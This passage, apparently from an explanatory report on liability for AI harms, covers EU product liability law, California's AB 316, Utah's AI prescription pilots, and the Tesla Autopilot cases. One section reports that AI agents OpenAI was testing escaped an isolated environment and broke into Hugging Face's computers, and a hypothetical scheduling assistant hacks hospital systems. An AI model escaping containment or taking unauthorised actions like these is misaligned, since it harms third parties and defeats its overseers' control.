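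Patients benefit from the program too, so perhaps they should share the cost of its mistakes. Strict liability can spread that cost through prices. Suppose the program reads 200,000 scans a year and misses 40 cancers, and ten of those misses do serious harm, costing each patient $500,000. If the developer had to pay for all ten, it would owe $5 million, which it could recover by charging $25 more per scan. Everyone who used the program would then share the loss, instead of the ten injured patients bearing it alone.

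The developer is also better placed than any patient to prevent the next miss. Suppose it could spare three of the ten patients by spending $1 million a year on better training data. That would prevent $1.5 million in losses, so a court might well find the developer negligent if it didn't spend the money, but only if the patient's lawyers found out that the improvement was possible. A developer that pays for every harmful miss has a reason to look for such improvements and to stop using the program where the risks outweigh the benefits. The economist Steven Shavell showed in 1980 that negligence law gives companies too little reason to limit such uses, because a careful company pays nothing however often it takes the risk.

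Public compensation schemes can also share the risks of modern production fairly, so the preamble to the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) goes too far in calling liability without fault the "sole means" of doing so adequately. New Zealand has a public scheme that compensates people injured by medical treatment without requiring proof of fault, and in return they generally can't sue for compensation. The patient might be better off under such a scheme, since she wouldn't have to prove a defect. But unless the scheme charged developers according to their safety record, the developer would have less reason to improve its program.

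### Objections to liability without fault

If a developer did everything right, a court order to pay is closer to a bill than a punishment, though the developer may still resent it, especially if newspapers report it as a finding of guilt. The developer knew roughly how many cancers its program would miss and could have insured against the cost. This argument is weaker for a small company, which a single large claim could bankrupt if it could not get affordable insurance.

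Strict liability can also make the safer option more expensive. Radiologists would have missed 80 cancers, and if a quarter of those misses also did serious harm, 20 patients would have been seriously harmed. The clinic would have to pay only for careless misses, so if four of the 20 were careless, it would owe $2 million. The developer owes $5 million for seriously harming ten patients and passes that cost on to the clinic. Other things being equal, the clinic saves $3 million by going back to its radiologists, and ten more patients a year come to serious harm. This is a good reason to apply the same rule to people and machines, though it doesn't show which rule that should be.

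Payment also doesn't give the patient anyone to blame, or tell her why the program overlooked her tumor. A negligence suit may serve her better in this respect, even if she loses, because lawyers have to examine what people at the company knew and did. Under strict liability they can focus on the product, and a company that expects to lose can settle before anyone has to testify. Kiener would say that the people who built and tested the program still owe her an answer after the insurer has paid. She might prefer the money if she had to choose, since she has medical bills and perhaps children, but a legal system can require both payment and an answer.

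### The European directive

Directive 2024/2853 replaces a 1985 European law that made manufacturers strictly liable for defective products but left it unclear whether software was a product. The new directive defines software as a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, and treats the developers of AI systems as manufacturers. An organization that develops a product for its own use also counts as a manufacturer, which could matter to a hospital that builds its own diagnostic program. Free and open-source software is exempt unless somebody supplies it commercially.

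Individuals can claim for death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of personal data. A manufacturer can't use a contract to escape these claims, even if its license terms disclaim responsibility, which is one of Nissenbaum's four barriers to accountability. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the patient can recover all of it from any one of them and leave them to divide the cost. She doesn't have to work out who contributed what, which deals with the problem of many hands as far as payment is concerned.

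A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that the public at large, rather than this patient in particular, is entitled to expect, or that the law requires. The patient could point out that courts must consider whether a product meant to prevent harm, such as a smoke alarm, failed to do so. A cancer detector seems to be such a product. A warning that the program misses 4% of cancers would not be enough to make a defective program safe. The developer could reply that nobody is entitled to expect perfection, and that its program misses half as many cancers as radiologists do. It could add that the existence of a better program wouldn't by itself make this one defective. Courts will have to decide how much weight to give the comparison with radiologists, and the directive offers little guidance.

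### Learning after sale

Matthias argued that a manufacturer can't justly be responsible for what a machine learns after the sale. The European Union has taken nearly the opposite view on the duty to pay. Under its product liability law, courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning when judging whether it is defective. The law's preamble adds that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behavior "should remain liable for behaviour that causes harm".

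The old law also let manufacturers defend themselves by showing that the defect probably arose after the product left their hands. They can no longer use this defense if the defect comes from software they still control, and being able to supply updates counts as control. If continued learning changes a product substantially, the law treats it as a new product from that moment. This restarts the ten-year period after which people normally lose their right to compensation.

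This weakens Matthias's worry that society must choose between blaming people unjustly and leaving victims to bear their own losses. A manufacturer that sells a learning machine can pay for the machine's later errors as a cost of business without having done anything wrong. This doesn't refute Matthias's argument, though, because he was writing about blame as well as payment.

### Help with proof

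A patient can rarely find out how a program works or what its developer knew. The directive therefore lets a court order a company to disclose relevant evidence once a claimant has made a plausible case, and the court can require the company to present it in a form that is easy to understand. Trade secrets can receive protection, but they are not a blanket excuse. The court must also presume certain things unless the company disproves them:

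- The product was defective if the company failed to disclose the evidence, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned.
- The defect caused the harm if the harm is of a kind that such a defect typically causes.
- The product was defective, or the defect caused the harm, or both, if technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely.

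The patient would probably rely on the last of these. She wouldn't have to explain how the program works, or even how that makes her case hard to prove. If the disclosed tests showed that the program misses far more tumors behind ribs than elsewhere, that would be good evidence of a defect, and a court might presume that the defect explains her all-clear letter. But a presumption can only make up for missing facts. If both sides know exactly how many cancers the program misses, she still has to persuade the court that the public is entitled to expect fewer.

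Lawyers disagree about how far these rules go. The legislators said they were avoiding a reversal of the burden of proof, but Sweden interprets the presumptions as reversing it in practice, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*. The directive doesn't define "excessive difficulties" or "obvious malfunction", so national courts will have to.

### The defenses that remain

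A manufacturer doesn't have to pay if it proves that obeying the law caused the defect. A court may reduce the payment if the patient was partly at fault, but not because someone else also contributed to the harm. The developer would owe her the full amount even if a careless doctor had ignored her cough for six months.

The *development risk defense* is more important for AI. A manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge that existed while the product was under its control. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, not what the company knew. If a published method would have exposed the program's trouble with tumors behind ribs, the developer can't use the defense, even if few careful companies had ever tried it.

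If there was no way to discover the defect, the patient gets nothing. The defense leaves victims to bear the cost of the least predictable errors, the errors that most concern philosophers who believe in a responsibility gap. It may encourage companies to develop useful programs, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that those who profit from a risk should pay for it. Member states may drop the defense, and Finland's draft law does. Germany, Sweden and at least seven others are keeping it, some with exceptions, according to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog. A patient harmed by an undiscoverable defect could therefore be compensated in Finland but not in Germany.

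### Four days before the deadline

A directive takes effect through national laws, and all 27 member states have until December 9, 2026 to pass them. In August, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found that only three had finished:

| Progress by August 2026 | Member states |
|---|---|
| Law adopted | Croatia, Hungary, Lithuania |
| Draft law prepared | Belgium, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Italy, Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia, Sweden |
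| First steps only | Austria, Bulgaria, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia, Romania |
| No known public progress | Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain |

Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands were expecting to adopt their laws in the autumn, so the number may have grown since. Others will almost certainly be late. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Ireland's government has said it will meet the deadline but had not published a draft as of December 4.

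If a state misses the deadline, the patient generally can't use the directive itself against a private company. She would have to rely on older national law, though she might be able to claim compensation from the state for its delay. The new rules also cover only products that first reach the EU market or go into service there on or after December 9. If the clinic's program was already on sale before then, the 1985 rules apply unless a later update substantially changed it.

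### The law that the EU dropped

The directive covers manufacturers and others who supply products, but not a clinic that only uses one. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive, which would have helped people sue anyone whose fault had led an AI system to harm them. It would have let courts order defendants to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that the defendant's fault had caused the system's output. Victims would still have had to prove the fault itself.

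In early 2025 the Commission announced plans to withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement. It formally withdrew the proposal later that year, during a wider debate about over-regulation that followed the American turn toward deregulation, according to Ganado Advocates' *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (2026). National negligence law therefore still decides most claims against hospitals and other users of AI. The proposal wouldn't have helped the patient, since nobody was at fault. It would have mattered much more if the clinic had skipped its monthly checks and she had needed to show that this caused the miss.

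### California bars one excuse

Since January 2026, a California law known as AB 316 has barred companies that develop, modify or use AI from defending themselves by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law's text is in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee acknowledged that no defendant had ever won with this argument, but Air Canada had tried something similar. Its chatbot wrongly told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could fly to his grandmother's funeral and apply for a discount afterward. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and ordered the airline to pay Moffatt about $812.

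The trade group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed an early version of the bill. They feared that courts would read it as banning any evidence about what an AI system had done, including evidence that somebody else was at fault. To address this concern, the final law allows defendants to present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people or organizations.

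A developer can't defend itself in court by saying that the program acted on its own, but it can still argue that nobody could have foreseen what the program would do, which is nearly the same argument. Much depends on how precisely the court describes the harm. Judges usually ask whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable, not the exact way it happened. A missed tumor is the kind of harm to expect from a cancer detector. The defense is more likely to succeed when a system does something of a different kind, such as a scheduling assistant that breaks into a hospital's computers to free up an appointment and shuts down a ventilator.

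AB 316 would make little difference to the patient. She would still have to prove carelessness or a defect, and American courts have not settled when software counts as a product. The developer and the clinic could also blame each other. The law may be most useful for stopping companies from spending years arguing that the machine is the wrongdoer. State laws against legal personhood for AI address the same worry.

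### Medicine without a doctor

When a doctor approves a program's diagnosis, the patient can sue the doctor for failing to check it properly. When no doctor is involved, she can sue the developer over the product or the clinic for choosing or monitoring it badly, but both may have been careful. In 2018 the FDA authorized IDx-DR, a program that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina without a doctor interpreting them. The following year, the American Medical Association adopted a policy that developers of autonomous systems must accept liability for misdiagnosis and carry insurance. Doctors have an interest in such a policy, but it also puts the cost on the people who can improve the program.

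American patients face another obstacle if a device went through the FDA's most demanding approval process. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that this approval blocks many claims under state law. Most AI devices have reached the market through easier routes, which usually leave more claims available. A patient could therefore have fewer rights against the maker of a program that the FDA reviewed more thoroughly.

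Courts could instead judge the program as they would a doctor. The patient would win if a competent radiologist would have seen her tumor, even if the developer had built the program carefully. She would lose if a competent radiologist could have missed it too. This would remove the clinic's financial reason to prefer the more dangerous human readers. But programs may soon find tumors that no radiologist can, and a developer whose program fell far behind the others could then still meet the standard.

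### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah has begun to test who pays when software does a doctor's job. Since January 2026, an AI system made by the company Doctronic has been processing prescription renewals for about 190 drugs for long-term conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. The system is not allowed to start new treatments, change doses or handle controlled substances. An error could still be serious, for example if the system renewed a drug that had become dangerous because the patient's kidneys were failing.

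The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) describes three phases of the trial. At first a doctor approves every prescription renewal before it goes to the pharmacy, then a doctor reviews each one soon afterwards, and finally doctors check only a random sample. In April, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board signed a letter asking the state to stop the trial. The department refused because doctors were still approving every renewal. The state later removed two drugs from the list.

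After five months, the system had recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the rest to a doctor, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* (2026). Doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. For the other 9%, or about six or seven of every 100 requests, they wanted more information, such as laboratory results, before approving. In the final phase, these renewals would go straight to the pharmacy, and a doctor would see only those in the sample. These are the cases in which a patient might later ask who was responsible, though a doctor's wanting more information doesn't mean that the renewal would have hurt anyone.

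It is unclear who must pay. Utah agreed not to enforce its rules on unprofessional conduct against Doctronic as long as the company keeps to its contract. But the *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) leaves injured people free to seek any legal remedy from the company. Doctronic must also cover claims against the two state offices that signed. Yet the company's terms of service disclaim liability for the system, as the Stanford health law professor Michelle Mello points out in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026).

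*AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that Doctronic also has malpractice insurance that holds the system to the same standard as a physician. That insurance may not pay an injured patient, because a malpractice insurer normally pays when its customer is liable, and Doctronic's terms deny that it is. A court might refuse to enforce those terms. In 1963, California's Supreme Court refused to enforce an agreement in which a hospital had made a patient give up the right to sue for negligence, but Utah's courts don't have to follow that ruling. Mello told Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts haven't decided whether the company bears a doctor's responsibility, mostly because nobody has asked them to. Utah could have settled the matter by making Doctronic accept liability as a condition of the pilot program.

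The state has since gone further. On October 5, 2026, Nolla Health began offering acne treatments that its software prescribes. A doctor approves the prescriptions for the first 100 patients in advance and reviews those for the next 400 weekly. After that, a doctor checks at least 10% of prescriptions each month. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) reports that each prescription carries a clinician's name even though no person writes it. The creams and gels carry little risk, but the same arrangement for a heart drug would put that clinician in a moral crumple zone, because their name would be on thousands of decisions they never saw.

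### California's suit against OpenAI

Governments can also sue over a risk even if no one has died. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped an environment meant to be isolated and broke into the computers of another AI company, Hugging Face. On November 16, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, alleging that it knowingly developed and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about safety. Bonta's office called the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

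OpenAI replied that California's suit seems to single it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. It added that it has strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has ruled on the allegations.

California accuses OpenAI of unfair competition and of creating a public nuisance, which means a harm or danger to a whole community. The state wants a judge to order changes and make the company give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, but it isn't asking for compensation for an injured person. It also wants penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). Florida had taken a more conventional approach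 in June, when it sued over ChatGPT and included negligence and strict liability among its claims, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

Foreseeability may matter in the California case, just as it does under AB 316. The complaint alleges that OpenAI told the state it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If some of those incidents happened before July, OpenAI would find it harder to argue that the attack was a surprise. OpenAI has described the attack as evidence that AI agents can now take "dangerous actions that no human directed". Where AB 316 applies, a company can't defend itself by arguing that no human directed the actions, but it could still try to show that it had no reason to expect them.

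## Who answers in law for a crash caused by an automated car?

Legislators have traditionally written traffic law on the assumption that every moving car has a driver, who must obey the rules of the road and can be prosecuted for breaking them. When software drives, they have to decide who takes over these duties. They have gone further in assigning responsibility for automated cars than for automated systems in medicine or weapons, although some of the most ambitious rules are not yet in force.

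### Who counts as the driver

The engineering body SAE ranks driving automation from Level 0, where a person does everything, to Level 5, where the car can drive itself anywhere. The levels depend less on how sophisticated the technology is than on how much a human has to do, as Kriebitz, Max and Lütge (2022), in *The German Act on Autonomous Driving*, point out. Three of them matter most in law:

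| Level | What the person in the car must do | Who is likely to answer for a crash |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Watch the road all the time | The driver, and the carmaker too if the system was defective |
| 3 | Take over when the car asks | Depends on whether the car asked in time and how the person responded |
| 4 | Nothing, within a set area or conditions | The carmaker, the software developer or the company operating the car |

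Level 3 is the hardest to deal with because the driver's duty begins in the middle of an emergency. According to a law firm's advisory in the National Law Review, some carmakers have retreated from Level 3 because of liability risk. Most court cases so far concern Level 2, where the law still treats the person behind the wheel as the driver.

### Benavides v. Tesla

On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, a Level 2 system that steers and controls speed. He was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the system's control of speed, when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). It passed a stop sign and hit an SUV parked off the road. The crash killed Naibel Benavides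 Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

McGee settled with Angulo and Benavides's family, who also sued Tesla. They argued that Tesla's warnings were inadequate and that the car should have had three more features:

- software that stopped drivers from using Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for, known as geofencing;
- a camera that checked whether the driver was paying attention; and
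- automatic braking for obstacles outside the car's lane.

Tesla had won the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, in which the driver had been drinking. According to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, Benavides was the first victim in such a trial who was outside the Tesla. This matters for fairness because a driver who misuses Autopilot weakens his own complaint against Tesla but not that of someone he hits.

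In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It valued the losses from Benavides's death at $59 million and Angulo's at $70 million, according to the law firm Singleton Schreiber. Tesla owes a third of this compensation, but all of the *punitive damages*, which are meant to punish a defendant and deter others:

| | Jury's figure | Tesla's part |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation for Benavides's death | $59 million | 33%, or $19.47 million |
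| Compensation for Angulo | $70 million | 33%, or $23.10 million |
| Punitive damages | $200 million | All of it |
| Total | $329 million | $242.57 million |

Punitive damages make up more than four-fifths of what Tesla owes, so the split of fault has little effect on the total. If the jury had found McGee 90% responsible and awarded the same punitive damages, Tesla would have owed about $213 million.

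### The appeal

In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. In November, Tesla was still urging the court to vacate the verdict, arguing that McGee's recklessness, not a defect, caused the crash (Curley (2026)).

In a motion after the trial, Tesla (2025) pointed out that McGee admitted he would not have crashed if he had been paying attention. Tesla also says that no car in 2019 could have prevented the crash. This is a good reply to the complaint about braking, but a weaker one to the complaint about geofencing. If Autopilot had been unavailable on that road, McGee would have had to steer and might have left the phone on the floor, or he might have reached for it anyway, as people do in ordinary cars. The verdict depends heavily on which of these is more likely.

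Benavides's family and Angulo reply that the jury heard enough evidence to conclude that McGee had been misled about Autopilot's safety (Curley (2026), *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). At the trial, their lawyer argued that even the name "Autopilot" showed Tesla's willingness to mislead people (Michigan Public (2025)). Tesla objects that the jury should not have heard statements by its chief executive, Elon Musk, about future self-driving cars. But such statements are relevant to why a driver would look away from the road if they shaped what drivers expected of the cars they already owned.

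The U.S. Chamber of Commerce calls the verdict against Tesla an "innovation tax" (*U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Benavides v. Tesla Inc. Eleventh Circuit*, 2026). It argues that Tesla could have limited its liability by leaving out driver assistance altogether, since nobody claims that every car needed the three missing features. An association of plaintiffs' lawyers replies that liability encourages companies to make safer products (Curley, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*, 2026).

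The Chamber is right that the verdict holds a manufacturer to a higher standard for a car with Autopilot than for one without it, but this isn't obviously unfair. A company that sells a system known to make drivers less attentive creates a danger that an ordinary car doesn't have, and it is reasonable to expect the company to do something about it. The Chamber's worry about hindsight is more persuasive. Florida law requires jurors to judge a 2019 car by what engineers knew in 2019, which is hard now that newer cars have cameras that watch the driver.

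Tesla's best chance may be to reduce the punitive damages. Tesla says that Florida allows them only for recklessness "equivalent to manslaughter", and that a Florida appeals court rejected them in 2025 in a similar Autopilot case, *Tesla v. Banner*. Florida also caps punitive damages at three times the compensation. Judge Bloom applied the cap to the full $129 million in compensation, which would allow up to $387 million. Tesla would apply it only to its own $42.57 million share, which would allow $127.71 million and reduce the total Tesla owes to about $170 million. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the court to throw out the judgment or at least lower the punitive damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*.

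The Chamber defends Tesla's reading with an example. A company that was 1% responsible for a $1 million loss would owe $10,000 in compensation, but under Judge Bloom's reading it could owe $3 million in punitive damages. That looks excessive. But one person's recklessness is no reason to punish another's more lightly, so percentages of responsibility are a poor way to measure blame, even though they are a sensible way to divide compensation.

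### The prosecution of Kevin Aziz Riad

In another crash in 2019, a Tesla ran a red light in Gardena, California, at 74 mph and hit a Honda Civic, killing two people. Prosecutors believed that the driver, Kevin Aziz Riad, was using Autopilot. He appeared to be the first person in the United States to face a felony charge over a fatal crash involving a partially automated driving system, according to Krisher and Dazio (2022).

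Aziz Riad pleaded no contest to two counts of vehicular manslaughter with gross negligence. He could have gone to prison for more than seven years, but in June 2023 a judge gave him probation. The probation lasted two years, according to Autobody News' *Tesla Driver in Fatal Model S Crash in CA Gets Probation*. He also had to pay $23,000 in restitution. One victim's wife blamed both Riad and Tesla and thought probation was too lenient, according to Claims Journal's *As Criminal Case Against Tesla Driver Wraps Up, Questions About Autopilot Endure* (2023).

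In December 2023, Tesla recalled more than 2 million vehicles to fix a defective system meant to ensure that drivers using Autopilot paid attention. Fortune (2023) reported that the Gardena crash was among those federal investigators had examined before the recall. The driver, Aziz Riad, got a criminal record for a crash that helped lead to the recall, while Tesla updated its software. Riad was not simply a moral crumple zone, since he could brake and had a duty to watch for red lights. But his conviction did not establish how much the defective system had contributed to the crash.

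Prosecutors have several reasons to charge drivers and leave companies to the civil courts. The driver of a Level 2 car has a clear legal duty to watch the road, and a few seconds of data can show that he didn't. The decision to sell a car without geofencing may involve dozens of people over several years, and a prosecutor would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that particular people, or the company through them, were criminally reckless. Companies also can't go to prison, and most can pay far more compensation than a driver can. When American prosecutors charged Boeing over the 737 MAX, they accused it of misleading a regulator, which is easier to prove than responsibility for the deaths.

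These reasons don't make serious charges against a driver inevitable. McGee also killed someone while using Autopilot, and the police only cited him for careless driving. The burden of proof doesn't fully excuse prosecutors for not charging companies, either. If Tesla is right about the standard for punitive damages, the Miami jury had to find conduct comparable to manslaughter in a civil case, though it needed only "clear and convincing evidence".

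### Britain's named company

The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* lets the government authorise a car to drive itself only if it can do so safely and legally with nobody watching the road. The government must set safety principles that aim for these cars to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", which is a stricter standard than matching the average driver.

Every authorised car must have an *authorised self-driving entity*, normally a company, which has general responsibility for keeping the car up to standard. The entity must be of good repute and financially sound, and is listed on a public register. If the car has nobody in a position to drive, as with a driverless taxi, a licensed operator must also detect and respond to problems during the journey.

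A person who sits in the driving seat while the car drives itself is a *user-in-charge*. This person can't be guilty of an offence that arises from how the car drives, such as speeding or dangerous driving, but still has to be fit and qualified to drive. The protection ends if the car asks the person to take over and the time allowed runs out. It also doesn't cover unpaid tolls, leaving the car illegally parked, or tampering with it so that it drives itself where it shouldn't.

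Britain's rules on taking over are much fairer to the human than Uber's test car, which gave its operator 0.2 seconds' warning. A British car must give the person enough time to prepare and take control, keep driving safely in the meantime, and cope safely if nobody responds. A person who takes over isn't guilty of an offence that results from something the car did earlier, provided they then drive as well as a careful driver could. But to use this protection in court, the person must prove that the car was driving itself at the time, so access to its data will matter a great deal.

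The protection would not have helped McGee, Aziz Riad or Uber's test operator, because their cars needed constant supervision. The law's marketing rules may be more useful to drivers like them. From January 7, 2027, companies may not describe a car as "self-driving", "driverless" or "autonomous" in marketing to British users unless the government has approved it as such, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026). "Autopilot" is not a restricted word, but the Act also makes it an offence to mislead people into thinking that an unapproved car can safely drive itself, and a name could contribute to that impression.

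The Act's main offences for authorised companies concern information, and it does not make a company guilty of a crime just because its car kills someone. Giving the government false safety information, or failing to provide what the rules require, can lead to up to five years in prison. The maximum rises to 14 years if the missing information would have revealed a greater risk of a particular kind of accident and such an accident then kills or seriously injures someone.

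Since a company can't serve a prison sentence, the Act also applies to individuals. A senior manager who agrees to the offence is guilty of it too. The government can also require a company to nominate someone to be responsible for its safety information, and that person shares the company's guilt unless he or she took all reasonable precautions. This arrangement resembles Champagne and Tonkens' proposal that someone accept responsibility in advance. It is fairer than appointing a scapegoat, because the person must consent and has a defence. But a junior employee could find it hard to refuse the job, and even harder to make a powerful engineering department hand over its test results.

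Most of this was not yet in force in mid-2026, including the authorisation of cars, the information offences and the protection for users-in-charge. Rules for issuing permits for automated taxi and bus services took effect on May 15, and the government consulted on its draft safety principles until September. It plans to implement the full Act in 2027, according to the *Automated Vehicles Act Implementation Programme*. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, which is already in force, an insurer must compensate people injured by an insured car that was driving itself, and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault.

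### Germany, California and Congress

In 2021, Germany passed the first comprehensive national law on Level 4 driving. It divides duties among three parties. The owner maintains and updates the car, and the manufacturer assesses its risks, provides training and watches for hacking. A human "technical supervisor", who need not be in the car, can approve certain maneuvers or switch off the automated driving. The car must be able to drive without constant supervision and to stop in the safest possible place if something goes wrong.

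German law also requires the car's software to put human life before property when harm is unavoidable, and forbids it to choose between people according to personal characteristics. Kriebitz and colleagues point out that the law doesn't specify whether breaking a traffic rule counts as a personal characteristic, so it is unclear how a car may treat a jaywalker. Victims have a simpler route to compensation, because German law has long made a car's keeper liable for the injuries the car causes, even without proof of fault.

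California has addressed a smaller problem, which is how to ticket a car with no driver. Since July 1, 2026, a police officer who sees an automated car make an illegal U-turn or pass a stopped school bus can issue a "notice of noncompliance" to the company. The state's motor vehicle department can consider these notices when deciding on the company's permits. The company must also provide an emergency hotline and a way for officers to speak to a remote operator. The notices are useful because they record dangerous driving before anyone gets hurt, but they don't determine who pays for a crash.

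Congress has not passed a law on liability for self-driving cars. The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026 would require manufacturers to submit a "safety case", a detailed argument that the car is safe, and would override state bans on making such cars. It passed a House subcommittee by 12 votes to 11 but was still before the full committee in the spring, according to the National Law Review. The bill would leave victims' right to sue unchanged. A rival Senate bill, the Stay in Your Lane Act, focuses more on limiting where automated cars may operate. The Trump administration is also drafting safety requirements for how these cars behave on the road (Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026)). Until some federal rule passes, who must pay will continue to depend on the state.

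### May owners fairly be made to pay?

The German philosophers Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin (2014), in *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles*, ask whether it is fair to hold the user of an automated car responsible for its crashes. They first consider a duty to watch the road and step in, which they accept as long as people can fulfill it and it reduces accidents, as may be the case while the technology is new. They argue that once users can no longer step in effectively, blaming them for failing to do so is a kind of defamation, because the state would be announcing that their inattention had killed someone when they never had a real chance to prevent the death.

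People probably could not stay alert enough to step in when an automated car is about to crash. German cars had about one accident involving injury per 1.46 million kilometers between 2005 and 2009. If an automated car had one every 2 million kilometers, someone who traveled 15,000 kilometers a year would wait an average of 133 years before needing to step in.

They then consider making users pay even if they have no duty to step in, because they chose to use a machine that they knew might hurt someone. One version charges the user whose car crashes, although that user did nothing different from the others and was merely unlucky. The usual defense of treating unlucky people more harshly comes from Thomas Nagel, who held that luck affects how much we should blame people, but only if they did something wrong. On his view, a careless driver who kills a child is more to blame than an equally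 careless driver who meets no child, but a faultless driver who kills a child isn't to blame.

Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin reply that no sharp line separates faultless drivers from careless ones, since every driver knowingly puts other people at some risk, perhaps on an unnecessary trip. They argue that it would be absurd for luck to count for nothing when a driver is blameless but for a great deal when the driver is very slightly at fault. This is a good objection to a sudden jump in blame, but a weaker one to the view that luck matters gradually more as the fault gets worse.

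They prefer that all users share the cost through a tax or compulsory insurance, possibly based partly on distance traveled. Suppose a million automated cars each travel 15,000 kilometers a year and have one injury accident every 2 million kilometers. That makes 7,500 accidents a year, which would cost $300 million at an average of $40,000 each. If all owners split this equally, each would pay $300 a year, instead of 7,500 unlucky owners paying an average of $40,000 each.

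Ordinary car insurance already spreads most of this cost, so the main advantage of their proposal is that it doesn't single out the unlucky owner as the wrongdoer. Its weakness is that an owner with good software pays as much as an owner with bad software, and the developer pays nothing. Charging owners more for models that crash more often would give developers a reason to improve them, since buyers would notice the higher charge.

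Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin want manufacturers to keep some liability, especially if they knowingly sell a car with a serious defect. But they would limit that liability if it threatened to stop the development of cars that save lives. Here they assume that automated cars don't raise the risk for any identifiable group, so this part of their argument would not apply in a country where the cars made walking more dangerous.

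### Who would answer for the woman's death?

In the pedestrian case, none of these systems would give the woman's family a good reason to seek compensation from the taxi's passenger, except perhaps for a small share of a common fund. The systems differ more in what they would require of the companies.

| System | Who would have to respond | What the family would probably get |
|---|---|---|
| American product liability | The developer, if the family sues | Compensation only if they prove a defect |
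| California's notices | The company, if the car broke a traffic rule | Nothing, since braking in its lane broke no rule |
| German law | The taxi company as keeper | Compensation without proof of fault |
| Shared tax or insurance | A fund | Compensation, but nobody to question |
| Britain's 2024 Act, once in force | The authorised company and the licensed operator | An official investigation; payment comes under other law |

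An American court could not give two-thirds of the responsibility to a driver, as the Miami jury did, because the taxi had no driver. The developer might argue that the woman was partly at fault for stepping into the road, or that cars which swerve more readily would cause other crashes. Much would also depend on the standard the court used to judge the taxi. If the court compared it with a reasonable human driver, the developer would have a good defense, because few human drivers would have swerved in time. Some scholars have instead proposed a "reasonable computer driver" standard, under which a court might expect a taxi that had detected the woman at once to use the empty lane.

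German law is the most reliable at compensating victims, and it also requires a human supervisor. But that supervisor could hardly have done anything in the second or two before the crash. Blaming the supervisor would repeat the mistake Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin warn about, which is holding people responsible for crashes they could not have prevented.

Britain's Act does the most to ensure that a named party is answerable. The family could look up the authorised company in a public register, and the government could require the company to produce its records and do everything it reasonably can to bring particular engineers in for questioning. Because these powers belong to the government, the family would depend on officials to ask the right questions and share the answers. Even with a company to answer them, the family might have nobody to blame. The company might have met its duty, since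 a careful and competent human might also have braked and stayed in the lane.

The company's legal position would be different if a second pedestrian died in the same way. By then its engineers would have replayed the log, and the company would know that its cars may brake in their lane when swerving would save a life. If the rules had required the company to report this and it had kept quiet, it could be guilty of the offence that carries up to 14 years in prison. So could a manager who had agreed to keep quiet.
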